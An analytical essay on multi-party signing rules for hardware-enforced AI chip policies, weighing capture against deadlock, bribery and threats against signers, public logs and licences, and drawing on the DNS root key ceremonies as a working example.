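Perfect party loyalty is an extreme assumption. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* argues that the major congressional checks on presidents came when different parties held the two branches, but it allows that courts are a partial exception. Gregory Elinson's *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers* argues that fights within a party can also restrain a president. Unified government is probably closer to the case where agency heads obey half the time than to full common control. Gardbaum's *Political Parties, Voting Systems, and the Separation of Powers* (2017) finds that parties and electoral systems affect how far power is dispersed under both presidential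 and parliamentary constitutions, so other countries can't avoid the problem by choosing a different constitution.

### How much deadlock is worth accepting

Replacing the two-branch rule with the all-branch rule lowers the chance of capture from 0.028 to 0.001 per term, but raises the chance of deadlock from 0.028 to 0.271 per update. A term has 16 quarterly updates, so the expected number of blocked updates per term rises from about 0.4 to 4.3. On these numbers, the stricter rule adds 144 blocked updates for each capture it prevents (3.888 / 0.027), so it is better only if one capture does more harm than 144 blocked updates.

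That could easily be true if a blocked update leaves last quarter's rules in place for another three months, but it is much less likely if every blocked update stops the chips that hospitals use.

*Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (Ray and Saraswathi, 2025) solves a similar problem for a bitcoin owner, who loses the full amount if a thief takes it or if the owner can't reach enough keys. The paper defines the threshold as the fraction of keys required, τ = k/n, and assumes that the owner can reach it with probability 1 − aτ²/2 and the thief with probability 1 − bτ²/2. The best threshold is then √((b − a)/(ab)). With the paper's illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 2.5, this is 0.77, between 3 of 5 and 4 of 5.

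In Ray and Saraswathi's model, a high threshold is worthwhile when it hinders the thief much more than the owner. That may not hold when one person controls several signers. Moving from 2 of 5 to 3 of 5 hardly hinders a president who commands three agencies. The chance of capture only falls from 0.109 to 0.1, while the chance of deadlock rises fivefold. Ray and Saraswathi treat signers as interchangeable, so their formula can't account for this shared control.

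Deadlock also does less harm if renewing the current rules takes fewer signatures than changing them, as Aarne and Petrie propose. Suppose new rules need all three branches but any two signers can renew the old ones. New rules still fail 27.1 percent of the time, but the chips lose their permission to run only if at least four signers refuse, with a probability of 0.1 × 0.19 = 0.019. But two obedient agencies could then keep renewing a favourable exemption for as long as the president liked. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) uses a similar asymmetry for AI agents that run on signed compute licences. An agent needs a larger margin of support from affected people to start than to continue, so small changes in opinion don't switch it on and off.

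### The price of enough signatures

Someone bribing signers will choose whom to approach and what to offer based on the signing rule. Suppose a bad update would cost each signer 100 if it passed, whether or not they signed it. Fully compensating three signers would cost 300, which appears to be the price of capturing a 3-of-5 key.

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that the real price can be close to nothing. In its scheme, the fixer would promise each of the five signers 1 for signing, plus another 100 if their signature turned out to be decisive. A signer who expects the update to pass or fail regardless gains 1 by signing. A signer whose signature is decisive loses 100 but receives 101. Each signer therefore does better by signing, whatever the others do, so all five sign. No single signature is then decisive, and the fixer pays only 5.

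This works under any counting rule short of unanimity, so a 4-of-5 key also costs 5 to bribe. Under 5 of 5, every signature is decisive and the cost rises to 505. An all-branch key costs 205, because the court and the legislative office are always decisive and cost 101 each, while the three agencies can replace one another and cost 1 each. For a president who already commands the agencies, a 4-of-5 key costs only 2, because the court and the legislative office can replace each other, but an all-branch key still costs 202. Requiring every branch to sign therefore protects against bribery much more than raising k from 3 to 4 does.

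The scheme requires signers who trust the fixer to pay and who care only about the outcome. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) rules out promises that depend on what other signers do. In its example, two of three committee members must approve, and each member would suffer a private loss that is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. A fixer who wants certainty and bribes two members must pay each of them 1, the largest possible loss, for a total of 2, because each is decisive if the other agrees.

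Bribing all three is cheaper. Suppose members agree whenever their loss is below some cutoff v. A member is decisive when exactly one of the other two agrees, which has probability 2v(1 − v). The expected loss from agreeing for a member at the cutoff is therefore v × 2v(1 − v), which is at most 8/27. The fixer can pay each member slightly more than this, or about 0.89 in total. With equal bribes to all five members, the same calculation gives a total of about 1.04 for a 3-of-5 key, 1.64 for a 4-of-5 key, and 5 for a key that requires unanimity.

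A signer who believes the others have already taken bribes will accept a smaller one. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, an earlier version of the same paper, cites testimony that the union leader Jimmy Hoffa tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the rest of the jury. A rumour that three agencies have agreed to an update could make the court panel easier to sway in the same way.

Dal Bó finds that the signers can't defend themselves just by talking to one another, because each still does better by taking the bribe. Enforceable agreements to punish anyone who takes it would raise the price of bribing them. Letting any single signer demand a unanimous vote would also raise the price, because the briber would have to compensate every signer in full. However, that right effectively gives each signer a veto, which brings back the problem of deadlock.

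### Who can check a signature

Someone who bribes signers needs proof of who signed to know whom to pay. A published multi-signature provides that proof. A threshold signature doesn't show who signed, but FROST's coordinator could tell the briber who took part, and a bribed signer who kept the session's messages could let the briber verify that signer's share of the signature. Voters still wouldn't know which signers to hold responsible.

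If signers could not prove what they had done, the fixer could pay only for the outcome. Dal Bó calculates that this restores the full price, which is 300 for the 3-of-5 key instead of 5. Public signatures help by making a bad signature harm the signer personally. If each signer loses another 20 in reputation by signing, the fixer has to cover that loss for all five, and the price is about 100. By Dal Bó's formulas, publicity matches secrecy for a 3-of-5 key only when the personal loss exceeds 150, one and a half times the loss from the update itself.

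Dal Bó therefore recommends secrecy unless public pressure on individual members is "strong and well advised". Legislators with informed voters may face such pressure, but judges with life tenure may not. But an ordinary threshold key is a poor way to get secrecy, because it hides the signers from the wrong people. Separate public signatures remain the better default if signers can expect to lose something by approving an abuse.

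### Threats as a cheaper offer

A fixer has to pay for a bribe that works, but for a threat to work, the fixer only has to spend enough to make it believable. A president who can dismiss agency heads already has a believable threat without spending anything more.

Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?* ("silver or lead"), model groups that can bribe officials or threaten them with violence. In their model, making threats easier to carry out increases corruption and discourages able people from taking office. Lessing (2017), in *Bribes and bullets*, argues that threats are also a bargaining tool. A government crackdown on drug cartels lets officials demand higher bribes, and cartels may respond with violence to bring bribes back down.

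Paying signers well so that they resist bribes may expose them to violence. *Plata y Plomo*, by Pulejo and Querubín, finds that criminal attacks on Italian municipal politicians increased significantly when their pay rose. Pulejo and Querubín attribute this to better-paid officials being less willing to serve criminal interests. A well-paid court panel might similarly be harder to bribe but more likely to need protection. Keeping secret which judge holds the signing device would hinder kidnappers, but not a government that can look up the name.

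### Which inputs anyone could measure

No policy keys are in use, so nobody has data on their capture, and every probability and price in the model is invented. Evidence could replace some of these numbers. Statutes and court rulings show who can dismiss each signer, and personnel records show how often presidents have done so. Election results show how often one party held every branch. Records of late or refused approvals in comparable bodies could give a rough rate of deadlock, and operators know how often their HSMs fail.

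The chance that someone attempts capture is much harder to estimate, as is how much it would cost to bribe a judge. The smallest probabilities also can't be tested, because a probability of 0.001 per four-year term means one capture every 4,000 years on average, and no modern court or legislature has existed that long.

Such figures also hold only if no single event compromises every signer at once, such as a coup or a hidden flaw in an HSM model that all five use. A 1 percent chance of such an event per term would raise the risk for the all-branch key from 0.001 to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.011. Buying HSMs from several makers would then help more than adding another signer.

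## Published designs for multi-party updates on AI chips

A signing rule offers protection only if the chip applies it. The flexHEG study describes in some detail how a chip could do so. The second part, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), includes a short program for checking approvals. The third part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), examines who should approve updates and what should happen when the approvers disagree.

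### How a chip would count signatures

The program takes the update file, a list of signatures labelled with signers' names, a stored table of authorised signers with their public keys, and the number of signers required, k. It first computes a hash of the file, a fixed-length fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. It then goes through the signatures one at a time, skipping any whose signer isn't in the table or has already been counted. It checks each remaining signature against the hash and the signer's public key, and adds the signer to the tally if the check succeeds. It accepts the update as soon as the tally reaches k, and rejects it if the list runs out first.

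Suppose the five-signer country uses a 4-of-5 rule and a file arrives with seven signatures. Two are from the trade department, which counts only once. One is from the justice ministry, which isn't in the table. The legislative office signed an earlier draft, so its signature doesn't match the hash, and the defence department's signature was damaged in transit. The energy department and the court panel bring the tally to three, so the chip rejects the update.

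The duplicate check compares names rather than keys, so if the table listed one public key under two names, its holder would count twice. Auditors therefore have to inspect the table as well as the program.

Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different updates. Replacing the whole system might require a supermajority, while changing a number within a set range might require a smaller majority. The lower threshold makes sense for a training ceiling that needs regular adjustment, but it gives a faction a reason to disguise large changes as small ones. If three agencies may raise the ceiling by up to 20 percent of its current value each quarter, they can double it in a year (1.2⁴ is about 2.07) without the court's approval. A fixed range, such as 80 to 120 units, would prevent this. A list of exempt data centres could also be passed off as a routine setting, so the chip should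 classify an update by what it changes, not by its label.

### Approvers that are states

In Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, the approvers are major states or groups of states, and the manufacturer loads their public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly. Every approver has to sign each new ruleset, so any of them can veto it. This makes abuse harder, but it also lets the approver most tolerant of risk limit how strict the rules can be. Agreement also takes longer with more approvers. Smaller states could share a single approver's seat.

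The main alternative is k-of-n voting, perhaps with more votes for some states and a few for large companies. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to resist it because a coalition could throttle a type of chip or model that mainly one state uses, perhaps to force that state to share its technology. A state is safe from this only if it can block updates alone. Aarne and Petrie say that takes n−k votes, but it takes n−k+1.

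They also see an argument for supermajorities, which could overrule a single state that was gaining too much power. States might accept this rule if they were unsure which of them it would constrain.

A domestic institution's veto may be weaker than a state's, because a state that refuses to sign has its own territory and armed forces, while a court panel may depend on the executive for its budget and guards. When Petrie and Aarne discuss domestic oversight, the adversary in their threat model is an AI developer that cheats covertly with a few trusted employees, as Volkswagen did with its emissions tests. They list the theft of authorisation keys as a possible attack, but their domestic model doesn't cover misuse by the government that lawfully holds the keys.

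*Governable AI* (2025) comes closer to a domestic split. It describes a module that checks an AI system's commands to a machine, such as a car, against signed rules. Any M of N authorised people can approve a rule, and the paper's example is a parliamentary majority. On AI chips, this scheme would let members of parliament sign individually, so a president would have to win over a majority of them instead of one official in a legislative office. In a chamber of 400, the 201 signatures would take up about 660 kilobytes at ML-DSA's middle security level, which a data-centre chip could easily handle.

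The rules in this design are also written in language close to ordinary speech, so that people without technical training can read them. That may matter more to a judge than the number of signatures. The paper's security proof assumes that nobody physically attacks the hardware and that the rules are adequate, so it does not cover a parliament that knowingly approves an abusive rule.

### Why expiry gives signers a weapon

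Petrie and Aarne propose a licensing scheme to stop owners from ignoring updates. The chip needs a new licence at regular intervals, and each licence specifies the oldest version of the rules the chip may run. The guarantee processor stops the chip if no licence arrives in time or if the chip's rules are older than the licence allows. The licence can travel by any route, including a data diode, a one-way link that lets data into a secure site but not out.

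Aarne and Petrie instead put an expiry date in the update and have a clock on the device track it. They suggest that the first versions, which will probably contain bugs, last perhaps a month, and that later versions last longer.

Petrie and colleagues explain that an off signal wouldn't reliably stop a chip, because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the signal. Withholding a renewal stops the chip without the owner's cooperation. Any scheme that can stop an unwilling owner therefore also lets somebody stop chips by doing nothing.

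Aarne and Petrie worry that an approver could hold the whole system hostage by refusing to sign updates. The most dangerous case they describe is a state that has found a way around the controls on its own chips and then refuses to sign updates for everyone else's. A president could do the same without a technical breakthrough if the government's own data centres ran on older chips without guarantee processors, since letting everyone else's permissions lapse would then do the government little harm.

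The proposed remedy is to let some of the approvers, anywhere from one to a majority, keep the current rules in force for longer. Simply requiring a certain number of approvers would not make this safe in the country with five signers, three of whom answer to the president.

| Signatures needed to extend the current rules | Can the three agencies extend alone? | Can the three agencies block an extension? |
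|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 of 5 | yes | no |
| 3 of 5 | yes | yes |
| 4 or 5 of 5 | no | yes |
| Any two of the three branches | no | no |

To prevent a bloc of b signers from extending the rules alone or blocking an extension, a k-of-n threshold must satisfy b < k ≤ n − b, so the bloc must hold fewer than half of the signatures. For a bloc of three agencies, that takes at least seven signers and a 4-of-7 threshold. Specifying which branches must sign achieves the same result with five signers, because the court panel and the legislative office can extend the rules together, and the agencies need one of them to do so.

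### Five signers under the basic configuration

In Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, all five signers must approve a new ruleset, any three can extend the current one, and each ruleset lasts three months.

In a normal update, the trade department drafts a rule that lowers the ceiling on training runs from 100 units to 80. All five signers sign the same file, and data centres install it on 1 March. Each chip checks the five signatures, raises its version counter so that no one can reinstall the old rules, and records 1 June as the expiry date.

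In May the president's circle proposes a rule that would slow the opposition party's chips. The court panel refuses to sign it, so the tally stops at four and no chip accepts the file. If the three agencies then extend the March rules, nothing changes for chip owners, and the veto has worked. But the agencies can extend those rules indefinitely, including any exemptions in them.

The agencies could instead refuse any extension until the court signs the May proposal. The court panel and the legislative office have only two of the three signatures needed to extend the rules, so every chip in the country, including those in hospitals, would lock down on 1 June. Unanimity gives the court a veto, but only for as long as it is willing to accept the blame for a lockdown. If any two branches could approve an extension, the court panel and the legislative office could keep the chips running while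 the dispute continued.

The president's circle might also try to replace the signers through an update that changes the table listing them. Under the basic configuration, the court panel would have to approve its own removal, but under a 4-of-5 rule the other four signers could remove it. The president could also put new judges on the panel without changing the table, and the chip could not detect the difference.

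Unanimity is risky here too. If a fire destroyed the legislative office's key and its backups, the other four signers could never replace it, and nobody could issue a new rule again. One possible compromise would let four signers remove the fifth after 90 days, unless the fifth signs an objection. A court that disagreed could object, but a signer who had lost their key could not. However, a chip's owner could withhold the objection from the chip, just as an owner could block an off signal. The chip would therefore need proof, perhaps from a public log, that the fifth signer had not objected.

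### Secret double signing

Letting a few approvers extend the rules makes another kind of cheating possible. Aarne and Petrie describe a case where all the approvers sign a stricter ruleset, but one or more of them then secretly sign an extension of the old one and keep using it in some of their own data centres. The chips there can't detect that a newer ruleset exists.

In the five-signer country, the three agencies could publicly agree to the ceiling of 80 units and then secretly extend the old ceiling of 100 at a site run by the security chief. The site would need no written exemption, because its chips would have a validly signed ruleset that everyone else believed was out of date.

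Aarne and Petrie suggest raising the number of signatures needed for an extension, but this makes hostage-taking easier. With three approvers and a majority requirement, any two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third. Chips could also report which version they are running and block downgrades to older ones. This would catch cheating at known sites, but an owner could claim that some chips had been lost in transit and move them to a secret data centre.

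The most ambitious remedy would put each approver's private key inside its own guarantee processor, which would number everything it signed and refuse to sign two conflicting rulesets or extensions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. The remedy would fail if a signer had kept a second copy of the key elsewhere, so it depends on how the signers created their keys.

### Fallback rules and ratchets

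A baseline ruleset would make expiry less of a threat. Petrie and colleagues propose always letting a small cluster of chips run any workload if it has little bandwidth to the outside. Authorities could also permanently approve particular workloads, such as answering queries with a specific model. A hospital that used an approved diagnostic model could then keep working through the June lockdown. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights. They expect it to make states more willing to accept k-of-n voting, because a state that lost a vote could let its rules expire and fall back on the baseline.

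The baseline's level is hard to set, and its code is hard to get right. Petrie and Aarne point out that a generous baseline leaves little to govern, while a very restrictive one is almost the same as having none. They also warn that nobody could fix a security flaw in the baseline without the chip owners' cooperation. Aarne and Petrie think the baseline would be very hard to build into early versions. Even a perfect baseline would protect only against having too little computing power, and would do nothing about a faction that had exempted itself from a ceiling.

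Rules about future rules could in theory prevent both abuses. In the talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025), who originated the concept, asked for updates that could irreversibly restrict later policies, so that rule-setters could make credible promises. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, think this is probably infeasible at first. Designers would need a formal language for rules and exact definitions, in that language, of notions such as "backdoor". They would also need a bottom layer of firmware that was correct from the start, because nobody could update it. Petrie and colleagues add that rule-setters might well choose not to restrict themselves.

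A ratchet is simpler because it only allows rules to become more permissive. Aarne and Petrie note that voluntary updates work almost this way, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. They can imagine a country or a treaty starting with very strict rules after a major AI incident, then permitting more kinds of work as evidence grew that they were safe.

A ratchet, which lets rules loosen but not tighten, protects against only some forms of domestic capture. It would stop the president's circle from slowing the opposition's chips, because that is a new restriction. But it would allow the security chief's exemption, which loosens the rules, and then make it permanent, because repealing it would tighten them. A country should want a ratchet only if it fears politically motivated slowdowns much more than it fears someone secretly gaining a lead in AI.

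### Keys outside the quorum

None of these arrangements matters if the chip also accepts updates signed with a key outside the quorum. If the manufacturer's key still worked on the guarantee processor, the manufacturer, or a government that compelled it to sign, could install a new checking program with k set to 1. The manufacturer's key should therefore either stop working after assembly or count as one approval among several.

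Other trusted parties are easier to overlook. Whoever loads the approvers' public keys at the factory could load the wrong ones. Petrie and colleagues warn that states able to approve their own workloads under the baseline could undermine the shared rules. Some designs also require a chip to prove its location by contacting a trusted server, called a landmark. If the chip identifies itself, the landmark's operator can disable it by ignoring its messages. Anonymous messages and landmarks run by several parties would reduce this risk. An audit of a policy chip should start by listing every key and server the chip trusts and who controls them.

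*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design that scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Its public keys are part of the circuit, so no signed update can change the keys or the signers. This also means that nobody can remove a stolen key or a captured signer. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage, and requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use a key. The paper does not address who those parties should be.

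Petrie also considers an attacker who destroys keys instead of stealing them. If every copy of the signing key disappeared, the chips would stop working permanently. Under a 4-of-5 rule, losing any two signers' keys would have the same effect. Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places, but each backup is another copy that a thief could steal.

### Licences for individual customers

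Petrie and colleagues distinguish between rulesets, which usually apply to everyone, and operating licences, which an authority can refuse to a particular customer. A president who wanted to stop one newspaper's chips would therefore find licences more convenient. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes licences as a "pause button" for AI development and relies on a central authority to control them. A faction could then gain control of the licences by capturing only that authority.

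In the scheme by Chandra and colleagues, much depends on the licence key even though many people can take part in the decision. People affected by an AI agent contribute money for or against letting it run. A formula adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total, so that many small contributions count for more than one large one. For example, five supporters who give 4 each score (5 × 2)² = 100, while one opponent who gives 36 scores 36. The agent may then run if the result also clears the required margins, even though the opponent gave more than the supporters combined.

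The result of the vote reaches the chip only as a signed licence. A keyholder could ignore the vote by refusing to sign, which would stop the agent when its old licence expired, or by signing a licence for an agent that had lost. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that whoever holds the key "is the governance authority" and call its custody "a first-class trust assumption". They mention a regulator, an escrow agent and a threshold of stakeholder representatives as possible holders, but don't choose among them. Their scheme also has a safety limit that overrides every vote, so the people who certify that limit could stop an agent too.

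They recommend pausing an agent and reviewing the case with due process, rather than shutting it down instantly. In the five-signer country, the court panel could hear from the newspaper before the newspaper's licence lapsed.

Even if the licence key is split, a coalition can stop the newspaper's chips by refusing to sign, and under a 3-of-5 rule or stricter, the three agencies could do this alone. Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a licence from any one of several states, so that all of them would have to agree before anyone's chips stopped. In the domestic version, the court panel alone could keep the newspaper's chips running. A 1-of-5 rule would be reckless for changing the ruleset, but it is probably the best of these defences against a targeted shutdown, as long as the general rules still apply to every licensed chip.

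The number of licences could still make the court's approval a formality. In an example calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand security blocks each, and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. The court's HSM would have to sign automatically for every customer on an approved list, so the judges' power would lie mainly in deciding who could change the list.

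### Public logs of signed updates

Dalrymple wants owners to be able to trust that the hardware will restrict their computing only under publicly disclosed policies, with no "secret lever" for shutting them down. One way to enforce this would be a public log, a list that an operator can add entries to but that nobody can remove entries from unnoticed. The chip would accept an update or an extension only if the log operator had signed a certificate, supplied with the file, confirming that the file was on the list. Some web browsers already require something similar for the certificates that identify websites.

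A log would make secret double signing much harder. The three agencies' extension for the security chief's site would have to appear in the log, where the court panel, the legislature and journalists could see it. Publication would also help against rules aimed at a political opponent, provided readers could tell what a rule did.

Signers may find it difficult to tell whom a policy targets. A list of 400 chip identifiers, for example, doesn't show that the chips belong to a newspaper. Dalrymple accepts that policies may contain some confidential data, such as material for testing AI models, and a faction could hide a target in that data. Designers could make chips reject any rule that names individual devices, but a faction could still target a chip type or cluster size that only its rival used.

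The log operator would become another keyholder. It could block an update by refusing to list it, or issue a certificate for an entry that it hid from the public. Requiring certificates from several independent logs would make hiding an entry harder, but it would give more operators the power to block updates.

Dalrymple suggests that policies might change as often as every ten minutes so that governments could respond to an AI emergency, but nobody could read and challenge a rule in that time. The chip could require ordinary updates to spend two weeks in the log before taking effect, and let emergency updates start at once but lapse after a few days. The signers would then have to stop anyone from renewing an emergency rule indefinitely.

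A log is weakest against refusals, because a refusal produces no file to publish. As Petrie and Aarne note, a signature proves that someone signed an update, but proving that someone did not sign would probably require evidence from every device that holds the key. The newspaper could publish its request for a licence so that everyone could see it had gone unanswered. This would show which signers had failed to act, but it would not turn the newspaper's chips on.

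### What only a working system could show

Ansari rates multi-party approval of training runs "speculative", the lowest of four feasibility ratings, because no prototype exists. The open questions include how to manage the keys, who chooses the signers, what to do when one of them doesn't respond, and how much delay approval would add. Ansari also notes that proposals to divide the power to disable chips among several jurisdictions are still only concepts.

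A design paper can show that a chip could apply a given rule and that the rule has no obvious logical gap, but not how officials would behave under it. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival states to argue that an agreement on chips could last. They assume that winning an AI race is worth up to 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement and that an uncontrolled race has at least a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Under those assumptions, a state gains from cheating only if it has at least a 74 percent chance of winning, since 1 / (1.5 × 0.9) is about 0.74.

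This result depends on retaliation, because in the model the other state abandons the agreement as soon as it detects the cheating. A court panel has no rival AI programme to use against a president, so the model gives little reason to expect a domestic split to be stable.

A trial on existing chips could answer some of the practical questions. Five public bodies could spend a year signing firmware updates for a small test cluster while observers recorded how long each body took, how often it refused, how many keys it lost, and how many renewal dates it missed. This would give a first estimate of how often such a system deadlocks in ordinary use. The results would be much less useful for judging the risk of capture, because few people would bribe or threaten a signer to control a test cluster.

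## The internet's root key ceremonies as an operating example

Nobody has yet asked five public bodies to sign chip updates for a year, but the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS) has had comparable protection since 2010. The DNS is the internet's directory, which turns names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. Under the normal rules, staff can use the key only when outsiders are in the room. The operator streams each session and publishes the scripts and software, so anyone can check how this split of control works in practice.

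### What the root key signs

To look up a domain name, a computer usually asks a resolver, a server run by an internet provider or a company such as Google. An attacker who sent the resolver a false address could redirect the user to a fake website. DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) let the resolver detect false addresses by checking a chain of signatures. The chain starts with the root zone, a file that lists every top-level domain, such as .org or .ua, and the servers responsible for it.

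The root zone has two signing keys. The zone signing key signs the list of domains whenever the list changes. The root key, formally called the key signing key, signs only a short list of public keys that resolvers should accept for the root zone, including the current zone signing key. Resolvers store the public half of the root key in advance, as an AI chip would store the public half of the policy key.

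Different organisations hold the two keys, as a Verisign engineer explains in *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (CircleID, 2023). ICANN, a Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's names and numbers, is responsible for the root key. Its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) manages it under the older name IANA. The American company Verisign holds the zone signing key and publishes the root zone.

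### One ceremony from request to signature

ICANN holds about four key ceremonies a year, at secure facilities in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. A month or two before each one, Verisign prepares a key signing request, a file with the public keys for the next calendar quarter. The file divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days, and each slot needs its own signature from the root key. Verisign also signs each set of keys with its zone signing key to prove that it has the matching private key.

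IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) requires at least nine people for a signing:

| Role | Minimum number | What the person does or controls |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony Administrator | 1 | runs the script and holds a guard key that fits every deposit box |
| Internal Witness | 2 | accompanies the administrator and attests that everyone followed the script |
| Safe Security Controller 1 | 1 | knows the combination of the equipment safe |
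| Safe Security Controller 2 | 1 | knows the combination of the credentials safe |
| System Administrator | 1 | fixes equipment that fails |
| Crypto Officer | 3 | holds the key to one deposit box in the credentials safe |

The administrator and a witness have to enter the safe room together, and neither knows the combination to either safe. The first controller opens the equipment safe, which contains a laptop and the HSMs that store the root key. The second opens the credentials safe, which contains a small locked box for each Crypto Officer. Each box opens only with both the officer's key and the administrator's guard key. It contains a smart card in a sealed, numbered bag, and the officer checks the seal and number.

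The laptop starts from a read-only disc, and three officers' cards activate the HSM. Staff then load Verisign's request from a USB stick. The signing program checks the file and shows its hash as a list of 32 words, which began "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk" at one ceremony in 2022. A Verisign employee, whose identity and employment the staff have verified, reads out the words for the file that Verisign sent. If they match the words on the screen, nobody has altered the file in transit, and the administrator tells the program to sign.

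The program produces a second file with signatures for all nine slots. The equipment and cards go into new sealed bags and back into the safes. Staff usually send the signatures to Verisign the next day, and Verisign publishes each one when its slot begins.

A signature may last no more than 21 days, so the root zone needs renewals, much like an AI chip with expiring rules. If the signatures lapsed, every resolver that checks them would reject genuine answers. The ceremony must therefore be held at least 33 days before the new quarter starts, to leave time to recover from a failure.

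### Three of seven officers, five of seven recovery shares

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), last revised on 3 October 2025, requires three of seven Crypto Officers to take part in activating an HSM that holds the root key. The officers must come from separate organisations with no affiliation to PTI, ICANN or Verisign. Each facility has its own seven officers, so there are fourteen in all. To block activation at a facility, five of its seven officers would have to refuse to take part.

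The root key ceremonies split control more weakly than threshold signing does, because each HSM contains the whole root key and the cards only unlock the device. The policy prescribes the same PIN, 11223344, for every card, so only possession of the cards matters. The cards also stay in the operator's safe between ceremonies, and each officer takes home only a metal key to a box in the operator's building.

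A separate group of seven outsiders, the Recovery Key Share Holders, protects against the loss of every HSM. Both facilities store encrypted backups of the root key. Secret sharing splits the key that decrypts these backups into seven shares, any five of which can rebuild it. Each holder keeps one share on a smart card in a bank deposit box or a similar place, and proves once a year that they still have it.

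Five dishonest holders couldn't forge anything without also getting a backup from an equipment safe. If three honest holders lost their shares, the other four couldn't rebuild the decryption key. That would be a disaster only if the HSMs had also failed, since staff and Crypto Officers could otherwise use a working HSM to create new shares for everyone. The recovery shares are more independent of the operator than the officers' cards are, but they are needed only when almost everything else has failed.

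### The safe that would not open

Davies (2020), the head of IANA, reports in *Root KSK Management in 2020* that for the first ten years, staff fixed every problem on the day of the ceremony. On 11 February 2020, a day before the fortieth ceremony, a safe in El Segundo failed during work to replace its lock. The lock accepted the combination, but the bolt didn't move.

ICANN postponed the ceremony and considered moving it to Culpeper, according to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020). A locksmith started drilling on Friday 14 February. One of the Crypto Officers describes the episode in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020). Drilling is the manufacturer's remedy for such a failure. The staff expected it to take a few hours, but it took about 20 hours over two days, partly because the drill triggered the lock's defences against burglars. The ceremony took place that Saturday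 evening, four days late by Davies's count.

The officers would have been harder to replace than the lock, because they had travelled from around the world for a two-day window and three of them were required to operate the HSM. Three managed to stay, but if one had left, ICANN might have had to change the site or reconvene later. The delay did not harm the root zone because Verisign already had signatures up to the end of March.

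### The pandemic ceremony

The next ceremony was due in Culpeper on 23 April 2020, when the pandemic had stopped most international travel. ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) record the four options the board had approved a week earlier. The first was to go ahead as planned. The second was to use only officers living in the United States, but Culpeper had exactly three of them, so a single illness would have stopped the ceremony. The third was to hold it in El Segundo with local staff. The fourth was to stop signing the root zone and ask resolver operators worldwide to turn off their checks. If ICANN did nothing, those checks would start to fail in July.

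ICANN chose the third option. Four of the seven El Segundo officers sent their credentials to four ICANN employees in the Los Angeles area, each to a different person. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* reports that only seven people were in the facility. According to Davies, all of them worked for PTI or ICANN. The officers followed the ceremony on a private video call, where they could raise objections. To avoid meeting again that year, the staff signed nine months of key lists instead of three. ICANN released them one quarter at a time, and Pavez (2020), its cryptographic key manager, announced the last transfer to Verisign on 16 November.

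The HSM received its three cards as usual, so the 3-of-7 rule was technically met, but everyone who handled the cards that day answered to the same organisation. The cards were therefore under common control, although ICANN had a good reason for this and did everything in public. Davies observes that spreading roles around the world to prevent collusion is "basically your worst enemy" when recovering from this kind of threat.

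When Davies first suggested using the cards without the officers, Myasoedov (2020) replied on a public mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. ICANN's board also listed a loss of trust among the risks, but judged a global failure of DNS lookups to be worse. Officials who had to renew the rules for AI chips would probably make the same choice if hospitals were about to lose their computing power.

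### New hardware and a new root key

ICANN had planned to replace the root key in 2021. According to a timeline from NOG.fi, a Finnish group of network operators, the pandemic stopped the preparations, and in-person ceremonies resumed only in 2022. In April 2023 staff generated a new key, but ICANN abandoned it because the HSMs were reaching the end of their product life. ICANN added a second make of HSM, changed its policy in March 2024 so that both makes could work side by side, and generated the present key on 26 April 2024. These delays happened without an attack on the system or an officer refusing to take part. Five chip-policy signers who all depended on one HSM model could lose a year in the same way.

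The switch to the new key took until 11 October 2026, following the schedule in IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. On 11 January 2025, IANA published the new key alongside the old one in a list signed with the old key. Many resolvers automatically accept a new root key after seeing it in lists signed with the old key for 30 days, so they should have trusted this one from 10 February 2025. IANA will revoke the old key in January 2027.

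The waiting period would be worth copying in AI chips. Someone who briefly controlled a policy key couldn't immediately install a replacement signer, and the other signers would have a month to notice the attempt. The chip would still need proof that nobody had objected.

ICANN announced on 15 October that the switch to the new root key had gone to plan and that it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reports no known major outages, but it mentions an administrator whose mail servers could no longer look up signed domains, so emails got stuck.

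Niiranen (2026), in *ASUS missed the key*, tested a one-year-old ASUS router. The Reddit website loaded but its images did not, because they came from addresses that the router could no longer verify. The router's latest firmware, from 31 August, still trusted only the old key, although its replacement had been public for 21 months. Third-party firmware for ASUS routers had included the new key since February.

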